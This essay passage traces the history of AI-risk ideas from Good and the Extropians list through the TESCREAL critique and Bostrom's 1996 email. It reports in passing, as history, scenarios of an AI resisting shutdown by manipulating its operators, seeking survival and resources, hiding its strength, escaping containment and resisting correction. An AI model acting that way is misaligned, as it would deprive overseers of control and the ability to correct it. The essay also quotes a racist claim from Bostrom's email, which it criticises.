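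I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, also explained in 1970 why people might be unable to switch off an ultraintelligent machine. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. He concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's motivation. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in the late 1990s.

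Because Muehlhauser was looking for precursors, he labelled old stories with terms that others invented decades later. This makes the early writers look more systematic than they were. Ryan imagined a program that hides its strength, but he gave no general reason to expect such a program. Still, Muehlhauser said he had hoped to find a good idea he didn't already know, but hadn't. By 2012 the field seems to have absorbed or rediscovered most of what the older writers had to offer.

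The lists mostly added detail to warnings that already existed.

| Idea | Earlier version | What list members added |
|---|---|---|
| AI could improve itself | Good, 1959 | How a program might rewrite its own code, and when the gains might run out |
| People may be unable to contain it | Good, 1970 | Yudkowsky's games with a human gatekeeper |
| It would seek survival and resources | Ryan, 1977 | Yudkowsky's correction that survival serves most goals, but not all |
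| Nations would race to build it | Cade, 1966 | Leitl's proposals to track hardware and researchers |
| People need AI to escape other disasters | Moravec, 1988 | Yudkowsky's estimates of the odds against nanotechnology |

Nothing in the timeline resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 design for an AI that treats its own goal as a hypothesis, or the long dispute about whether uploads should come first, so these are the most likely to have originated on the lists. However, the timeline stops at 1993 and the list's first five years are missing from the public record, so it is hard to say exactly who thought of what.

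### How a few transhumanists built a field

In 1970 Good also called for an association to study ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The timeline lists no such association. The Singularity Institute opened thirty years after his call, and its founders had met through the Extropians list. Mostly transhumanists acted on the old arguments, although anyone could have done so.

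Evans (2023) claims more broadly in *Extropia's Children Redux* that cryptocurrencies, effective altruism, the rationalist movement and modern thinking about AI all descend from one obscure 1990s mailing list. The list's personal connections to AI safety are easy to document, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg all wrote to it. The financial connection is less complete. FHI depended on funding from James Martin and later from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, the group that had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. The transhumanists therefore had to convince outsiders, which took years.

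In *Effective Altruism*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) gives a more critical account of the same history. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and Gleiberman calls their movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists made themselves respectable by talking about safety instead of progress while promoting the same technologies as before. She calls this inoculation, admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack.

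She has some good evidence. In 2002 James Hughes advised transhumanists that they would win more support by concentrating on safety and fairness. That year the Singularity Institute also asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, a question that effective altruists later asked about every charity. But public relations cannot explain where the fear came from. Den Otter wanted to delay AI in 1999, and Leitl wanted to hold it back in 2000. Both were arguing with other transhumanists and had no public to reassure. Yudkowsky's change of mind meant giving up the plan he had founded his institute to carry out. A wish for respectability may explain why the worry spread, and how people worded it once they needed donors.

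By the 2020s, newcomers no longer had to encounter the extropians' ideas in their original form. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues imagine an undergraduate who reads *Superintelligence* in a student club, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on web forums. They name effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as the field's core ideas. They say its members sustain it through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried strengthened the field in 2022, and it survived the bankruptcy of his exchange later that year.

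Some researchers came to the subject from mainstream AI, the best known being Stuart Russell. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, thirteen years after a paper by Bostrom, in a field that most academics had considered fringe. But his textbook was citing Yudkowsky by 2009, so Russell knew the transhumanists' work well before he opened the centre. His interest began outside the transhumanist mailing lists, but he isn't a fully independent check on their ideas.

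### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published the best-known attack on this ancestry in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important concerns in ethics. Gebru and Torres object to the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more intelligent than any that exists. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind much of this effort to Anglo-American eugenics.

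The paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on where anybody's ideas came from. According to its abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system that has a specific use, but they can't properly test the safety of a system that nobody has defined. This argument also gives some support to people who fear AGI, since a powerful machine that nobody can test is frightening to build.

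The argument linking transhumanism to eugenics is historical. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's distinction between two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children, while second-wave eugenicists rely on genetic engineering and similar techniques, often through the choices of individual parents. Globaia's summary of the paper connects transhumanism with the first wave through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in the 1950s and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

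The connection to eugenics is real, and it goes back further than Huxley. Bell and Taillandier report that Haldane and Bernal both supported eugenics. Haldane attacked other eugenicists for treating racial and social inequality as natural, yet he still wanted to stop "the inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born. But these men wanted to change human heredity, while the fear that machines would take over also reached the extropians through Butler, Turing and Good, whose arguments don't depend on any theory of heredity. So eugenics is an important part of the history of human enhancement, but a much smaller part of the history of AI risk.

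Historians also disagree with the idea of a single bundle. Bell and Taillandier describe transhumanism as a loose constellation, dominated first by socialists and later by liberals. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds three ideas of who or what makes the future: the free individual remade by technology, the market, and the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term. More, Hanson and Bostrom, respectively, would be natural examples. The archive supports her, since Hanson and Hughes could not agree on a minimum wage for uploads, and Leitl thought Yudkowsky's benevolent AI would be a despot. Gebru and Torres allow for some of this variety. According to Globaia, they don't claim that everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of them, and they accept that many people who work on AI are unaware of the connection.

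The science journalist Adam Becker attacks many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025), but he relies more on science than on the origins of their ideas. He argues that there is no good evidence for the space colonies, immortality and superintelligence that technology billionaires promise. If he is right, the extropians were wrong regardless of their politics.

### Bostrom's message and his apology

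In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres also published the most damaging document from the Extropians list, a message that Bostrom sent in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. The thread was about offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom wrote that black people are "more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant average IQ and might be wrong about the facts, and said he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He said most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, and he wrote out that declaration with a racial slur to illustrate the point. He concluded that such bluntness might be a poor strategy with outsiders, though he and many others on the list would appreciate it.

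Torres found the message in 2022 and asked other people in the thread whether it was genuine. Bostrom apparently heard about this from Sandberg and published the message himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom (2023) called the message disgusting and said that it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". He said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal education, nutrition and health care lead to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He said he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, and left that question to others. He denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

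Torres objected that Bostrom seemed worried mainly about publicity and had never withdrawn the claim about intelligence. The second complaint is fair. Bostrom rejected the message as a whole, but he did not say that the claim was false, or explain why he had said he believed it if it did not represent his views even then. Torres also finds it hard not to conclude that Bostrom still believes it, but Bostrom's refusal to discuss the question doesn't establish that. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, according to the extract he added to his page.

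Torres also points to Bostrom's published work. His 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that people might become less intelligent because the less intellectually accomplished have more children. He and Sandberg mentioned the same correlation between accomplishment and number of children in 2017, and Torres notes that one of the studies they cited compared the test scores of black and white people. This is better evidence that some transhumanists took up an old eugenic worry than a single e-mail is, but it does little to show that the worry shaped their views on AI. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant long before natural selection could have much effect.

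### Replies from the left and from effective altruism

Although Hughes had attacked Hanson's uploads as a dismal elitist future, he and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, argued against Gebru and Torres in the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and discussed the subject on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They compare the idea of a toxic bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley elite to a conspiracy theory. They think the label lets critics treat a complicated set of philosophies as one thing, and they want the left to develop its own vision of the future rather than reject futurism. Hughes is defending a movement he helped to lead, but his career also supports his argument, because he spent years opposing the libertarians the acronym groups him with.

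Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism, concedes more in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calling the label useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both take for granted that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would notice similar agreement between Republicans and Democrats, who all think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting all of them. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

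Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within thirty years. This is mostly right, but some people accept the same odds and still disagree about how much future generations count.

### When is an origin evidence?

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, but origins matter when people can't check the claim for themselves. A reader can test Good's argument about self-improvement step by step, so it doesn't matter who Good was. When Yudkowsky predicted that superhuman AI would arrive in 2020, readers had little to go on except his judgement, so they had reason to ask how he had formed it.

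The useful question is whether a group would have believed something even if it were false. Suppose that a group would believe a claim with probability $t$ if it were true and $f$ if it were false. Learning that they believe it should multiply the odds of the claim by

$$\frac{t}{f}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that people who join a list because superintelligence excites them have a 90 per cent chance of expecting it soon if it really is near, and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely to be near should move only to 53 per cent on learning that a member expects it soon. If the figures were 60 and 10 per cent, the same person should move to 86 per cent.

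The extropians' confidence that superintelligence was coming is therefore weak evidence that it was. Their fear of it deserves more weight, because many of them hoped to become superintelligent themselves, and Yudkowsky had wanted to hurry it along. People have less reason to invent bad news about something they want. This argument became weaker once the Singularity Institute began asking for money to prevent the disaster. It is also weaker because stories about the end of the world have always attracted believers.

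Counting the people who agree can mislead in the same way, because a hundred researchers who learned the argument from one another provide much less evidence than a hundred who worked it out separately. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, and Russell's textbook cited Yudkowsky. In the field that Ahmed and colleagues describe, one community advises students on careers, runs competitions and publishes forecasts.

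By this standard, Bostrom's 1996 message is relevant wherever he asks readers to rely on his judgement. One example is his 2002 estimate that the total existential risk is at least 25 per cent, which no reader could derive from his paper. A reader who trusts him less because of the message may reasonably give the estimate less weight. The message has no bearing on whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction.

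A group's origins can also explain what it failed to consider. Butler wanted people to give up machines for good, but the extropians hardly discussed giving up AI. Leitl, who went furthest, wanted only to delay it until people had uploaded their minds. Gebru and Torres ask why so many researchers treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence. Part of the answer may be that some of the first people to study AI's dangers also strongly wanted its benefits.

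The part of the case for AI safety that owes most to transhumanism is a claim about how much the danger matters. Gleiberman draws attention to Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which he calculated that colonising the local supercluster, the vast collection of galaxies that includes our own, one second sooner would allow more than $10^{29}$ extra human lives. This looks like a reason to hurry, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that the resources of space would last a billion years. A year's delay then wastes a billionth of their value, whereas lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth. The reduction in risk is worth a delay of

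$$0.01 \times 10^{9} = 10^{7} \text{ years}.$$

Someone who thinks, as Hughes did, that people who don't yet exist have no rights doesn't have to accept this calculation, but still has an ordinary reason to stop an AI from killing the eight billion people alive now. Brennan points out that Torres and Yudkowsky have opposite opinions of transhumanism, yet Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause.
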